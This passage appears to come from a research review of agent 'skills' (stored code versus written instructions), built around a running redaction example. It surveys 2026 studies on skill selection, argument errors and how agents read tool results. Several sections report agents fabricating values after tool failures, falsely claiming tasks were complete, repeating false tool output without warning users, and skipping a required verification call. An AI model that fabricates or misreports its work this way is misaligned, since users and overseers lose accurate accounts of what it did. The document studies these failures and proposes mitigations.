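- In a task about controlling a heating and ventilation system, all three trials ran the same solver, but noise in the simulated sensors changed how long the temperature took to settle (50.0, 58.5 and 77.5). The slowest trial failed.

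In the heating example, unlike the others, the variation came from the environment, and a fixed program would have been exposed to it too. In the other three, someone who had read the package could not have known which course the agent would take.

Taking more steps didn't keep agents from failing. Fourteen tasks had both a fully correct trial and a trial that scored zero, with no recorded error in either. In eleven of them, the failed trial used more steps than the successful one. Some of those extra steps were probably attempts to recover from earlier problems, but the scheduling task shows that extra steps can also make things worse.

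In a second experiment, Tan and colleagues took the tasks that an agent had failed in one run and looked for constraints it had violated. They then rewrote the skill to emphasize the neglected instructions, for example as a checklist, without adding new advice, and ran each task three more times. Averaged over the five agents, 16.0% of the retries succeeded, with a range from 7.0% to 30.7%. Tan and colleagues conclude that some failures occur because agents ignore useful instructions already in the skill.

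However, trying again without the emphasis might have worked as well. In Liu and colleagues' data for the human-written packages, each of the 110 failed trials has two companion trials of the same task with the same unedited package, and 44 of those 220 companions (20%) passed. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different harnesses, but both include DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with which Tan and colleagues recovered 15.8%. Their three retries make the estimate steadier but don't separate the effect of the emphasis from the effect of another attempt. Retries with the unedited skill would do that. GPT-5.5 in Codex recovered 30.7%, so emphasis may well have helped there.

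### Running the saved script without an agent

In a separate condition, Liu and colleagues removed the agent and ran a saved entry-point script directly. The script scored 71.4% on average, close to the full system's 74.9%, and only three tasks had mixed results. If two of a task's three trials were picked at random, one would pass and the other fail roughly 16% of the time for an agent with an evolved package and 2% of the time for the script.

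The scripts were hardly more correct than the agents. Each condition had 76 trials that finished with wrong output, and the counts in the table imply that the scripts failed about 25 tasks in all three trials. After seeing one trial of a script, a person could have predicted the other two almost every time, including the failures.

Part of this contrast is guaranteed, because a program without randomness gives the same output for the same input. The conditions also differ in more than whether they use an agent. The researchers produced the condition without an agent separately, so its scripts may differ from those in the packages. reSolve also had no package for nine tasks, so the agent worked on those unaided. On one of them, a bathroom repair task, the agent passed one trial out of three, which adds to the mixed results in its row.

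A more important limit is that Liu and colleagues reran each script on the same task and input files they had used to evolve it, and the search had already used the grader's verdict on up to twelve attempts. A script that contained numbers suited only to those files, or even the finished answer, would have scored just as well. The experiment shows that a saved procedure can repeat a job reliably, but not that it will work on a new job of the same kind, which is the reason for storing a skill.

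Code written for many jobs usually leaves some decisions open. Cheng and colleagues tested a published skill for converting medical units on a task that involved harmonizing laboratory results. The converter required the original and target units of each value. The agent had to identify the values that needed conversion by comparing them with normal physiological ranges, remove incomplete records, and standardize the number formats. The code made the conversion predictable, but not most of the task.

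Liu and colleagues recommend that a package leave as few consequential choices as possible to the agent. Their results suggest that this approach suits some kinds of work better than others. With reSolve, scores were highest for office work (92.9%) and natural science (87.6%), where tasks tend to have a well-specified output. Scores were lowest for software engineering (51.7%), cybersecurity (55.5%) and finance (55.6%), which they describe as needing more open-ended exploration. Each category contains only 5 to 16 tasks, so the exact scores are unreliable.

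A better test of transfer would run each evolved script on fresh inputs, with and without an agent, and compare correctness and agreement between trials. The agent's freedom might be an advantage there. Suppose reSolve had evolved a redaction script on the March customer file, and the script listed that file's five personal columns. It would produce the same clean copy of the March file every time, but it would miss a new column such as `mobile` in every run on the May file. An agent working from the twelve written steps would probably notice the column in most runs and miss it in a few.

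## Deciding to call a skill and choosing its arguments

When Liu and colleagues ran reSolve's saved scripts without an agent, people had already chosen the script and its input files. In ordinary use, the agent has to notice that a skill fits the request, decide whether to use the stored code or do the job some other way, and supply the arguments.

### Choosing from a description

An agent usually first sees a skill as a name and a short description, whether the procedure is code or written instructions. *Scientific Agent Skills* (Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of 163 research skills that its authors build and maintain. Of these, 105 come with scripts and 58 leave all the coding to the agent, but the agent chooses both kinds from the same kind of entry, with a description of about 67 tokens. The contents of a script can't influence the choice, because the agent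 hasn't opened it yet. Voyager finds its JavaScript functions in a similar way, by comparing descriptions.

Suppose the description of `redact` is "Overwrites columns in a CSV file", and a user asks the agent to get the May customer list ready for an outside marketing firm. The agent has to work out that the list contains personal data and that `redact` can remove it. A description that mentioned personal data and sharing files outside the company would be better, but it would help the twelve-step written skill just as much, so turning the steps into code doesn't make the agent more likely to pick the skill. One possible exception is a harness that offers the function as a tool and always shows the agent its parameters, because seeing `columns` might make the agent slightly more likely to think of using it.

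The choice gets harder when several skills resemble each other. Kassis and colleagues scored every pair of descriptions in their library by shared words, giving rare words more weight, on a scale from 0 (no shared words) to 1. For a typical skill, the most similar other description scored only 0.15. The closest pair, at 0.40, was datamol and rdkit, two chemistry toolkits. Some descriptions include hints about when to prefer a neighboring skill, and these cover 17 of the 20 closest pairs. But the skills for infographics and scientific schematics scored 0.36, and neither description mentions the other skill.

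This measures only wording, and an agent could still confuse two skills whose descriptions share no words, such as "redact personal data" and "anonymize customer records." Kassis and colleagues say that their scores don't establish what an agent would choose and that no harness reports a selection rate, so the 0.90 in the earlier calculation remains a guess. The true figure is probably below 1 in many settings, since Han and colleagues found that agents recognized a relevant skill more often when its full text was already in their instructions.

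People can reduce this uncertainty by naming the skill in the request, which is the first rule in the library's advice to users. The harness can also run code without waiting for the agent to think of it. In *Harness²*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had one model rewrite another agent's harness to suit each task. In OpenCode, one of the two harnesses they started from, the agent has to load a skill through a special tool, whereas a plugin runs inside the agent's tool-use loop. The company could write a plugin that redacts every file before the `upload` function sends it. The agent would no longer have to remember to redact the file, although it could still bypass the plugin by sending the file with another command.

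In most packages, a script runs only if the agent decides to run it. When Xu and colleagues' system found that an agent never reopened the documents it had written, the system added a checking script and a standing instruction to use it. The system also sent back any new skill that lacked a sentence about when to use it, though the presence of that sentence doesn't guarantee that an agent will recognize the right moment.

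### Calling, copying or rewriting

An agent that has found a written skill must write its own commands, as a reader would expect. With a code skill, an agent that has a shell can call the stored function, edit a copy of it, or write something else that does the same job, so a reader who assumes it will call the function may be wrong.

It may write a replacement because it never noticed the function, or because the job looks too small to need one. For the May file it might run this:

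```python
import pandas as pd

table = pd.read_csv("may.csv")
table = table.drop(columns=["name", "email", "phone_number"], errors="ignore")
table.to_csv("may_clean.csv", index=False)
```

Suppose the telephone column in this file is called `phone`. The stored function would have written nothing, because `phone_number` doesn't exist. The replacement skips the missing column without reporting an error, so every telephone number stays in the "clean" file. Someone who had read `redact` would have predicted an error message.

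A copy can go wrong in a less obvious way. If the May list is an Excel file, the agent might copy `redact` and change only `read_csv` to `read_excel`. The copy still makes its new file name by replacing `.csv`, which doesn't occur in `may.xlsx`, so it saves the redacted table over the original file in the wrong format. Nearly every line of the copy matches the stored function, but the stored function would have failed to open the file and left it intact.

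Agents sometimes leave supplied code unused. *AgentScript-Eval* (2026) tests agents on 100 tasks that involve writing, repairing or improving programs in AgentScript, a language that Salesforce customers use to define customer-service agents. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 several versions of a skill pack. Versions 2 and 3 were live plugins with 40 skills, helper scripts and a language server, which is a program that analyzes code and reports errors. The agents did not start the language server on any task with either version.

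The agents did check their work, but with a compile script that the harness supplied. The script was a simpler way to get much the same information, so ignoring the server was reasonable. Still, a person inspecting the plugin could easily have expected the agents to use the server in every run. The pack's prose had a large effect. Version 3 differed from version 2 only in the guidance for writing AgentScript, which the researchers shortened at the entry point and split into smaller reference files. With the same executable files, the share of tasks that Opus 4.8 fully solved rose from 14% to 37%, and the share for Sonnet 5 rose from 16% to 23%. Each model attempted each task once per version, so part of the difference may be chance.

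*A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows in more detail how agents treat code that they do use. Coding agents wrote programs for simulated robots, for example to hang a wrench on a hook or insert a USB-C plug, and revised each program after receiving a report on how it performed. The agents had a library of 30 general skills containing 72 scripts, and in the main comparison they also had scripts from a human expert's solution to each task.

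In that comparison, the agents had instructions to copy a skill's scripts into their own program, where they could edit them. The researchers then compared each line of the agents' first programs with the library and counted a line as new if it matched nothing there. New lines made up 24% of the code for Claude Opus 5 (at the "xhigh" setting), 18% for Opus 5.5, 12% for Claude Fable 5.1, and 4% to 7% for Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra.

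After two rounds of feedback, the three models that wrote more new code succeeded 64% to 77% of the time, compared with 44% to 48% for the other four. Chen and colleagues conclude that expert skills act as a boundary for weaker models and a scaffold for stronger ones. If that holds more widely, the most successful models will be the hardest to predict from their skill libraries, because they depart furthest from the stored code.

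The evidence for that trade-off is suggestive but fairly thin. It comes from ten settings of eight models on five tasks, and the models differ in many ways besides how much they copy. GPT-6 Sol gained 20 points from feedback while changing only about 35 lines per revision, and all of that gain came from one task. The line count may also understate how much a program departs from the library. If an agent copies a grasping script and changes one number, almost all of the program counts as reused, though the robot may now close its gripper in the wrong place.

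### Hiding the source

A library's owner can prevent copying by letting agents run a script without reading it. Chen and colleagues tested Opus 5 without the expert scripts in three conditions, to separate a skill's interface from its code. In the full-library condition, agents could read the general skills' source and copy it. In the documentation-only condition, they saw what each skill does, what input it needs and how it can end. To use a skill, an agent named the script in its program, and the system ran the stored version. In the tools-only condition, agents had no skill library, just 70 to 78 basic tools for moving the robot, planning and processing camera images. The documentation-only and tools-only conditions had 25 runs each, five per task.

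The harness ran each program briefly before scoring it, to check for crashes. Across the two restricted conditions, there were 7.4 crashes per 100 agent sessions, or about 24 in 325 sessions. The rate was 0.5 per 100 in the experiments on feedback, where the same model mostly had the full library, and 3.6 in the comparison of models. The agents in the restricted conditions fixed every crash, and none of the failures remaining in their final programs came from a bug or a misused tool.

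The higher crash rate is only weak evidence that calling a function is harder without its source. The figure mixes agents that had documentation with agents that had no skills at all. The experiments on feedback also reused many first programs that already ran, so they had fewer chances to crash. Even so, the documentation-only design clearly helps with predicting behavior. When a program names a script, the stored version runs, so a person who has read that version knows which steps the robot's software will take. The person still has to predict which script the agent will name and what arguments it will pass.

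Agents may also fail to make full use of the skills they have. In one task, the robot must drop a 150-millimeter syringe through a 55-millimeter opening, so it has to turn the syringe upright first. The human expert's program builds a model of the obstacles and the gripped syringe before it plans a path. No agent working without the expert scripts built an equivalent model, and 17 of 19 first programs carried or released the syringe lying flat over the opening. Most runs without expert scripts included a general skill that reconstructs obstacles from camera images. Some agents may have used it for part of the job, but they didn't combine it with the other steps as the expert had.

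### Errors in the arguments

Even when the agent calls the stored function, it can pass the wrong arguments. Suppose a user asks the agent to remove personal data from `tickets.csv`, a file of 3,150 support requests with the columns `ticket`, `name`, `email` and `notes`. The table shows five mistaken calls and what `redact` does with each.

| Call | Mistake | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `redact("tickets.csv")` | No list of columns | Python reports an error and writes nothing |
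| `redact("tickets.csv", "email")` | Text instead of a list | The function looks for columns called e, m, a, i and l, and returns an error |
| `redact("tickets.csv", ["name", "e-mail"])` | No column has that name | The function returns an error |
| `redact("tickets_old.csv", ["name", "email"])` | Wrong file | The function redacts the wrong file and reports success |
| `redact("tickets.csv", ["name", "email"])` | The notes are missing from the list | The function reports success, and personal data stays in the file |

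The second call fails only because the file happens to have no columns named after the individual characters in the text it was given. Python treats a piece of text as a series of characters, so in a file with columns `a` and `b`, a call with `"ab"` would pass the function's check, add a new column called `ab`, and leave the two original columns unchanged.

The last call causes the most trouble. The function redacts both columns and returns "3150 rows written to tickets_redacted.csv". It works as its author intended and would pass all the unit tests described earlier. But one of the notes reads "Daughter Ana will call back, 555-0188", and it is still in the file the company sends out. A reader of `redact` who knows the call can predict this result exactly. The agent made its mistake earlier, when it turned "personal data" into a list of two columns.

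A written skill leaves the agent the same choice, as Monday's and Tuesday's runs showed. The short list in the call makes the mistake easier to find afterward, but not easier to predict.

Optional arguments, which `redact` doesn't have, cause trouble of their own. Some of Chen and colleagues' tasks use a robot with two arms. Every movement command accepts an arm number, and if a program leaves it out, arm 0 moves. In the cable-routing task, the expert's program uses the other arm to hold the far end of the cable. A program that left out the number there would move the wrong arm without producing an error, so the researchers warned about this in the agents' instructions. If the arm number were required, leaving it out would produce an error.

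A value can also be unusable despite having the right type. In two of the tasks, the tool that finds objects in camera images accepts any text as a query but recognizes only the names of colors in the scene. "Orange" finds the USB-C plug, while a query that names no color produces an error. The tool's manual didn't mention this, so the researchers had to add it to the instructions.

### How often the arguments are wrong

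Recent experiments provide more evidence about errors that a computer can detect than about mistaken intent. Across Chen and colleagues' experiments on models, feedback and skills, 3% of the brief trial runs crashed, mostly because of type errors, programs that wouldn't load, and arguments that a tool didn't accept. So at most about 3% of these runs had argument errors that stopped the program immediately. Agents repaired 88% of the crashes once they saw the error message.

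Many more programs ran to the end and did the wrong thing. Among the final programs' failures, 49% involved an object in the wrong place, and in 93% of those cases the program finished without an error. So in roughly 46% of all failures, the program misplaced an object and gave the agent no error message. This group would include programs with wrong arguments, such as a grasp height that is slightly off or a wrong target position. A program can also misplace an object by using a poor strategy, so the 46% isn't a rate of wrong arguments.

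*AgentScript-Eval* found a similar gap. An AgentScript program declares the type of every input and output, and the compiler rejects programs that break the language's rules. In the best configuration, 98 of Opus 4.8's 100 programs compiled, but only 37 passed all the tests of their behavior. The other 61 did something the task didn't ask for. The paper gives examples that closely resemble argument errors. A program can compile and still ask the customer to confirm a simple lookup because one setting is true instead of false, or store two results in each other's variables.

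### What schemas and refusals can catch

A schema is a machine-readable description of a function's arguments. It gives each argument's name and type, marks which are required, and can list the allowed values. A harness can check a call against the schema before running it. For `redact`, this check would catch the call without a list of columns and the call that passes `"email"` as plain text. For the robot, the schema could list the permitted color names, so the agent would see them before writing a query.

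Column names are harder because they differ from file to file, so the schema can't list them in advance. Only the function can check them, after it opens the file. A schema also won't catch a call that names the wrong file or leaves out the notes column, since `tickets_old.csv` and `["name", "email"]` both have the right type.

Schemas also cover less in practice than they might seem to. In many skill packages, the agent runs a script by typing a shell command, such as `python scripts/redact.py tickets.csv name email`. In OpenCode, as Xu and colleagues set it up, the agent loads skills through the skill tool but runs standalone scripts through the shell. The harness then receives the whole command as one piece of text, which is a valid argument for the shell, so any check on the number and type of the values has to happen in the script.

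Programs that an agent writes are harder to check than single calls. Chen and colleagues' harness examined each revised program before running it and accepted only tools on an approved list. It rejected 9% of the agents' first attempts at a revision, in every case because the program worked out a tool's name while running, so the checker couldn't determine in advance which tool it would use. The agents never asked for a forbidden tool. Requiring tool names to appear literally in the code made the programs easier to check, and each rejected program needed only one more round to fix.

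A function can also refuse to work until it has the information it needs. Some of the robot skills do this. A grasping skill may decline an object that is too wide for the gripper, and the program can then switch to another method. For redaction, the author could require a decision about every column:

```python
def redact(path, decisions):
    table = pd.read_csv(path)
    undecided = [c for c in table if decisions.get(c) not in ("keep", "remove")]
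    if undecided:
        return f"Error: say keep or remove for {undecided}"
    columns = [c for c in table if decisions[c] == "remove"]
```

The rest of the function stays the same. If the agent now mentions only `name` and `email`, the function stops before any file leaves the company and returns the names of the forgotten columns, `ticket` and `notes`. The same would happen with a column such as `mobile` that first appears in next month's file.

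The agent can still answer "keep" for `notes`, perhaps because the marketing firm would find the remarks useful or because it hasn't read them. A required field guarantees an answer, but an agent in a hurry may give whatever answer makes the error go away. The author could take that choice away by writing "always remove notes" into the function, but then the function would be wrong for files whose notes contain only product codes.

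### Deleting a code skill

People sometimes delete a skill because it is faulty or because they want the agent to stop doing something. If the company deletes `redact`, a reader can be confident that this exact function won't run again, but it is much harder to predict what the agent will do instead. The next time a user asks for a redacted file, the agent can write a few lines of pandas like those in the earlier replacement.

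The new version will probably keep the steps any programmer would think of, such as overwriting names and email addresses. It may lack the precautions that someone added to the stored function after a mistake, such as stopping when a column is missing. The agent may also write a different version each time, so the company would lose the consistency it wanted from a stored function.

Agents can often do much of the same work after their skills are deleted. Voyager completed nearly all of its new tasks without its skill library, though more slowly. *AgentScript-Eval* found something similar when it removed the whole skill pack, both guidance and code. Opus 4.8 still wrote programs for the tasks, and 64 of them compiled, compared with 98 with the best pack. It also used nearly twice as many tokens.

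Deleting a skill sometimes removes an ability. Chen and colleagues' library includes a skill that traces a cable in camera images. In the tools-only condition, the agents had the basic image tools, but their final programs never picked out the cable in any cable-routing test. Deletion is most likely to change what an agent can do when the stored code holds knowledge that the model can't easily reproduce.

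The researchers had to work fairly hard to make the skills unavailable. They blocked most of the agents from reading the library's files and left them little more than one shell command, which checked their programs. The system that ran the programs loaded only the skills allowed in that condition. In early runs, before the researchers removed the expert's scripts from the experiments on feedback, agents had copied the human solution. An ordinary coding agent often has a full shell and access to old project folders, where copies of a deleted function may survive.

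Copies also complicate repairs. If the company fixes the bug with capital letters in `redact`, every later call uses the corrected version, but any script that an agent pasted the old function into still has the bug. Other files may also keep referring to a function that no longer exists. If a SKILL.md file tells the agent to run `scripts/redact.py` and that script is missing, the agent may write its own. Xu and colleagues' system checked for this and sent back any harness with a skill that relied on a missing script.

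Deleting a function is an especially unreliable way to forbid what it does. If the company removes the `upload` function because it no longer wants customer files to leave its network, the agent can still send them with any command-line program that reaches the internet. To prevent that, the company has to block the connection or withdraw the password for the outside service.

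## How the agent reads what a skill returns

When `redact` finishes, the harness adds the return value to the context as text, and the model reads it with the rest of the context. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) note in *Same Error, Different Recovery* that a tool's failure also reaches the model only as text in its history. The model still has to decide what the text means, what to do next and what to tell the user, so it can give a false report even when the code worked.

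The earlier call that left `notes` off the list of columns returned "3150 rows written to tickets_redacted.csv", which is true. If the agent then writes "I removed all personal data from 3,150 tickets", it has turned a statement about rows into a false claim about personal data.

Long results cause a different problem: the agent can miss the right value in them. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), agents answered 158 multiple-choice questions by running a geochemistry simulator, whose reports could reach 846,800 characters. In one condition the agent received the report, and in the other it received a table of contents and chose which lines to read. The agents computed the correct value about as often in both conditions, but they answered with it less often when they received the table of contents.

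### What "0 rows changed" can mean

Suppose a programmer gets tired of errors about missing columns and rewrites `redact` to skip any column it can't find. The new version returns the number of rows it altered:

```python
def redact(path, columns):
    table = pd.read_csv(path)
    found = [c for c in columns if c in table]
    old = table[found]
    changed = (old.notna() & (old != "[removed]")).any(axis=1).sum()
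    table[found] = "[removed]"
    table.to_csv(path.replace(".csv", "_redacted.csv"), index=False)
    return f"{changed} rows changed"
```

A user asks for a copy of `calls.csv` without telephone numbers. The agent calls `redact("calls.csv", ["phone_number"])` and gets back "0 rows changed". Someone may have already redacted the file, or the column may be blank. The column may also be named `phone`, in which case the function has just saved every number in a file whose name ends in `_redacted.csv`. An agent that assumes the file was clean will tell the user there was nothing to remove and may then send the file out.

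A reader of this code can predict the return value exactly for either file, but not which explanation the agent will settle on.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, found the same ambiguity in commercial web services. In one people-search service, a query for the seniority level `vp` returned 28,417 results and the same query with `vice_president` returned none, with no error either time. The researchers gave twelve models ordinary tasks that used such services and looked at the 94 runs that ended on an empty result. In 41% of them the agent told the user that there was nothing to find, and in 12% it made up a figure. Agents tried another search term in only 11 runs, and none of those found the data. Most of the answers did include some hedging, which helps a little, but the user knows even less than the agent about what went wrong. (The researchers are affiliated with the company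 whose platform they used to reach the services, which they disclose.)

They suggest repeating the query without the filter, since a large unfiltered result shows that the data exists. For `redact`, the equivalent is to print the header row. Repeating the query can backfire, because one model in the study dropped the filter and then treated the unfiltered result as if it were filtered.

### When the result is missing or incomplete

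An empty result is one of several kinds of tool result that can't support an answer. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) built 1,024 test items in which a model must call a tool to look up an exact value, such as an account balance, and always gets an unusable result. They counted an answer as dishonest if the model asserted a value that the result couldn't support, or withheld the value for an invented reason ("I am not able to access account balances"). Their main analysis covers 688 items and one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

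The model was dishonest in 10.2% of cases with a neutral prompt and 14.1% with a prompt instructing it to base its answer on the tool's value. The rate was 24.7% with the default prompt of CrewAI, a framework for building agents, although that figure comes from a simpler single-turn test. Nearly all the dishonest answers asserted a value. The researchers also read the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks, and none included instructions for what to do when a tool fails.

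The type of failure mattered much more than the prompt. The table shows results for the prompt with the 14.1% rate, with 86 items per row.

| What the tool returned | Marked as | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| A "[REDACTED]" placeholder instead of the value | Success | 45.3% |
| A garbled value | Success | 23.3% |
| Outdated information or an unavailable value | Success | 18.6% |
| Data without the necessary field | Success | 14.0% |
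| No data | Success | 8.1% |
| A reply that stops before the value | Success | 3.5% |
| A server error | Error | 0.0% |
| A time-out | Error | 0.0% |

The two highest rates need careful reading because the researchers also count a model as dishonest if it repeats the unusable text as the answer. A user told that the balance is "#Zx!!" will notice the problem, unlike one given an invented sum. Still, the model honestly reported the failure every time the tool marked it as one.

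Adding a short paragraph of instructions to the prompt cut the rate from 14.1% to 0.87%. The paragraph requires the model to write a line giving the retrieval status as OK or FAILED before it answers, and it lists what counts as a failure. Other instructions to check the result, which didn't name a failure state, reduced the rate only to 4.5% and 6.5%. Every item had an unusable result, so these figures don't show how often the added paragraph would make a model reject a usable one. A judge from the same model family labeled the answers, and the researchers checked its labels against a person's on only 30 of them.

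Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 longer tasks with real files and databases. The agents ran on two Llama models, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers made a chosen tool call fail in one of nine ways, but each task had another route to the answer. Across 2,100 runs, the agents answered correctly 45.6% of the time, asserted a wrong or unsupported answer 17.3% of the time, and otherwise reported failure or gave no result. The rate of wrong or unsupported answers ranged from about 6% for DeepSeek-V4 to 26% for the smaller Llama model.

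Partial data caused the most false answers, 38.3%. In one case, an agent received half the rows of a table and reported total revenue for the whole table as $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. When the researchers replaced partial data with an explicit refusal at the same point in the task, false answers fell from 35.2% to 16.0%. They call the underlying mistake silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts faulty data when it first receives it and builds on it.

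Truncated results led to few dishonest answers in Sethi and colleagues' test but many false ones in Kaynar and colleagues'. The likely reason is that Sethi and colleagues cut the reply off before the requested value, so it was clear that something was missing, while Kaynar and colleagues left a plausible set of rows. A redaction agent is more likely to receive a plausible but incomplete set. If the export of the 3,150 tickets stops halfway, the original `redact` will process the first 1,575 and return its usual success message, "1575 rows written to tickets_redacted.csv".

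Clear errors also worked less well in the longer tasks. Agents that were denied permission still gave a false answer in 15.3% of runs, perhaps because a task with several steps gives them other data they can use to construct one.

Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor. Once an error had appeared, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviewed the agent's steps and could send the agent corrections. Before the agent submitted its final answer, ordinary code checked whether the answer's main values appeared in any tool output, and recomputed some totals. False answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8%, and correct ones rose from 45.6% to 56.3%.

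The monitor helped much less with partial data, where false answers fell from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of those 324 runs it never stepped in, because it starts after an error and there was none. The code checks didn't help much either, since a total computed from half the rows agrees with the rows the agent received. A prompt that told agents never to make up a value reduced false answers after explicit errors, but not after partial data (38% without the prompt, 40% with it).

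### Trusting a wrong result and ignoring a right one

In these experiments the tool failed to supply something, but a tool can also return a complete, ordinary-looking result that is wrong. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered the results that 14 models received from a web search, from another model that summarized documents, and from a code executor, which runs programs the agent writes. A search result might name a former German chancellor as the current one. For the code executor, they multiplied or divided the printed numbers by a factor of up to two and reversed the sign in half the problems.

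The models repeated the false content in 68.0% of the search runs, 40.1% of the summary runs and 35.5% of the code runs. Some of this is unavoidable, since a model that doesn't know the answer has to rely on its tools. But even on questions that a model had answered correctly without a tool, the false result replaced the right answer in 56.4% of the search runs, 26.8% of the summary runs and 33.5% of the code runs.

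The code executor is the closest match to a code skill. When six of the models received the same wrong outputs as information from the user, they adopted them in 1.8% of cases, compared with 40.2% when the outputs came from the executor. The two set-ups differ in more than presentation, but the size of the gap suggests that agents trust a program's output partly because it comes from a program.

Some models noticed a conflict but used the false result anyway. In code runs where two Qwen models adopted the wrong number, their reasoning mentioned a conflict 88% of the time for one model and 96% for the other, and it often contained the right value. Across search and code runs, all the models together warned the user in only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated a false result.

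The opposite error is to call a tool, get a correct result and not use it. The scheduling agent in Liu and colleagues' trials did something like this when it replaced its solver's correct answer. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) measured the error with 750 tasks in which the tool returns a different value from the one the model probably remembers. Seventeen of 19 models ignored the result in 0.7% to 5.5% of tasks. The other two, both Llama 3.1 models, did so in 11.2% and 30.4%. Models more often skipped the call altogether, in 12% to 29% of tasks.

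*MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) tested both errors with the same 542 factual questions and found that four small instruction-tuned models mostly repeated the tool's answer, whether or not it was right. When a model's own answer was wrong and the tool's was right, the models followed the tool 86.0% to 93.1% of the time. When the model was right and the tool was wrong, they kept their own answer only 6.5% to 17.1% of the time.

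If an agent nearly always repeats what a function returns, someone who knows the return value can guess much of the agent's report, including the false parts. For example, if a bug in `redact` makes it miscount rows, the agent will probably report the wrong number to the user, even if the agent has doubts.

Teaching agents to be more skeptical can make them reject good results. After Varlamov and colleagues fine-tuned a Mistral model, it kept its own correct answers 53.4% of the time, up from 10.9%, but followed correct tools only 57.9% of the time, down from 86.0%. Prompts had smaller effects. When Yang and colleagues told models to compare results with their own knowledge, false content in search runs fell from 75.4% to 67.6%, but accuracy with correct search results also fell, from 94.2% to 90.9%. Telling models to verify conflicting results with more tool calls largely preserved accuracy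 and reduced how often they adopted wrong code outputs from 40.2% to 30.4%, but it helped less with search.

### Designing the return value

A skill's author can't change how the model reads, but can make the skill's results clearer so the model has less to guess. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of 15 tools in the ToolUniverse environment, suggests that clearer results are often the right place to start. Among the problems it confirmed, missing data or fields came up 38 times, misreadings by agents 5 times, and false claims of success or poor error handling 4 times. The audit is illustrative rather than representative, but it matches the other findings on unclear results.

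For the call log, the version of `redact` that skips missing columns could return this instead of "0 rows changed":

```python
{
    "status": "column_not_found",
    "rows_read": 2140,
    "rows_changed": 0,
    "columns_not_found": ["phone_number"],
    "columns_left_alone": ["date", "phone", "notes"],
    "written_to": None
}
```

If the file were already clean, the status would be `nothing_to_change` and `columns_not_found` would be empty. The agent no longer has to work out which case applies, and in this example it can also see the correct column name.

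*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying company agents, makes a similar distinction for lookups. It labels each piece of evidence as resolved, empty match, lookup error or stale, and an agent without all the evidence it needs has to hold back or ask a person. Whether an empty match proves that something doesn't exist depends on how complete the source is.

Counts help when the agent has something to compare them with. With `rows_read`, the agent can tell an empty file from a clean one, but not whether 2,140 rows are the whole original log or half of it. The skill's author could add an argument for the expected number of rows, taken from the system that exported the file, and have the skill return an error if the numbers differ. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) points out that when a lookup returns only the first matching record, the agent can't tell whether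 one record matches or two, unless the lookup also returns the total. In `redact`, returning the list of unchanged columns would show the agent the second `email` column, which pandas renames `email.1`.

Naming the units in a result prevents simpler mistakes. If the function returned "5 changed", the agent might tell the user that it had redacted five customers when it had redacted five columns. A field called `columns_changed` makes the unit clear.

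The status also has to match what the program did. By convention, a command-line program returns 0 when it succeeds. *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026; not the team that studied overreliance) tested 156 commands that normally stop to ask the user a question. With the input closed, as most agent harnesses leave it, 18 of them (11.5%) returned 0 without doing what they were supposed to do. For example, `rm -i` asks before it deletes each file, and without an answer it left the files in place. The researchers built a wrapper that tells the agent what a waiting program needs, and false claims of success across five models fell from 34 to 9.

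A return value can also imply more than the code checked. In a case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash called a tool that checks whether the timestamps in some records line up, and accepted its approval as full confirmation. The records were implausible because of their locations, which the tool doesn't check. Similarly, `redact` should list the columns it overwrote rather than return "file is clean", because it can't detect whether the notes contain telephone numbers.

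Error messages can tell the agent how to recover. In Li and colleagues' tests, the platform's own checks rejected bad calls with a list of the legal values, which an agent can use to correct its call. The companies behind the services sent back only "Invalid input: HTTP 400", which leaves the agent to guess. An error can also wrongly suggest that an action failed. If `upload` times out after the file has arrived, an agent that tries again will send it twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes a wrapper that first checks whether the action has already taken effect.

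*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) recommends returning only the fields the model needs, because irrelevant details may distract it. The harness matters too, because it determines where the returned text appears. Woo and colleagues kept the failed call in the history and repeated the error in a new user message, with a sentence on what to do next. On a benchmark with deliberate tool failures, this raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. On a second benchmark, it made no measurable difference.

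The earlier calculation gave both forms of the redaction skill a probability of 0.97 that the agent reads the result correctly. These studies suggest that this probability depends heavily on what the skill returns. If one call in ten returns something unclear, and the agent misreads 40% of those results and 1% of the rest, it reads about 95% of all results correctly. The probability that everything goes as stored is then 0.81 for the code skill. If better return values reduced the misreading rate to 1% for every call, that probability would be 0.85. The average gain is modest, but it comes from the calls in which something has gone wrong.

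### Reading results without a return value

An agent that follows the twelve written steps also gets text back, but from the individual commands it chooses to run, and there may be no result for the job as a whole. The model produces many of the intermediate results itself, such as the list of columns with personal data, and then writes the summary. For example, no output in the trajectory supported the claim in Monday's report that all twelve steps were complete.

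*AgentAbstain* describes a more extreme case, in which a model made up its results without calling any tool, although its instructions required it to call a verification tool first. A reader of the trajectory can spot a missing call if the skill names the tool. If a step says only "check the notes for personal data", the agent may do this by reading them, which leaves no separate result to compare with its statement that they are clean. Looking for the answer's values in tool outputs, as Kaynar and colleagues' monitor does, is of little use in that case.

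A written skill can require a status line like the one Sethi and colleagues added to their prompt, but the model writes that line. In `redact`, the program sets the status by a rule that anyone can read and test.

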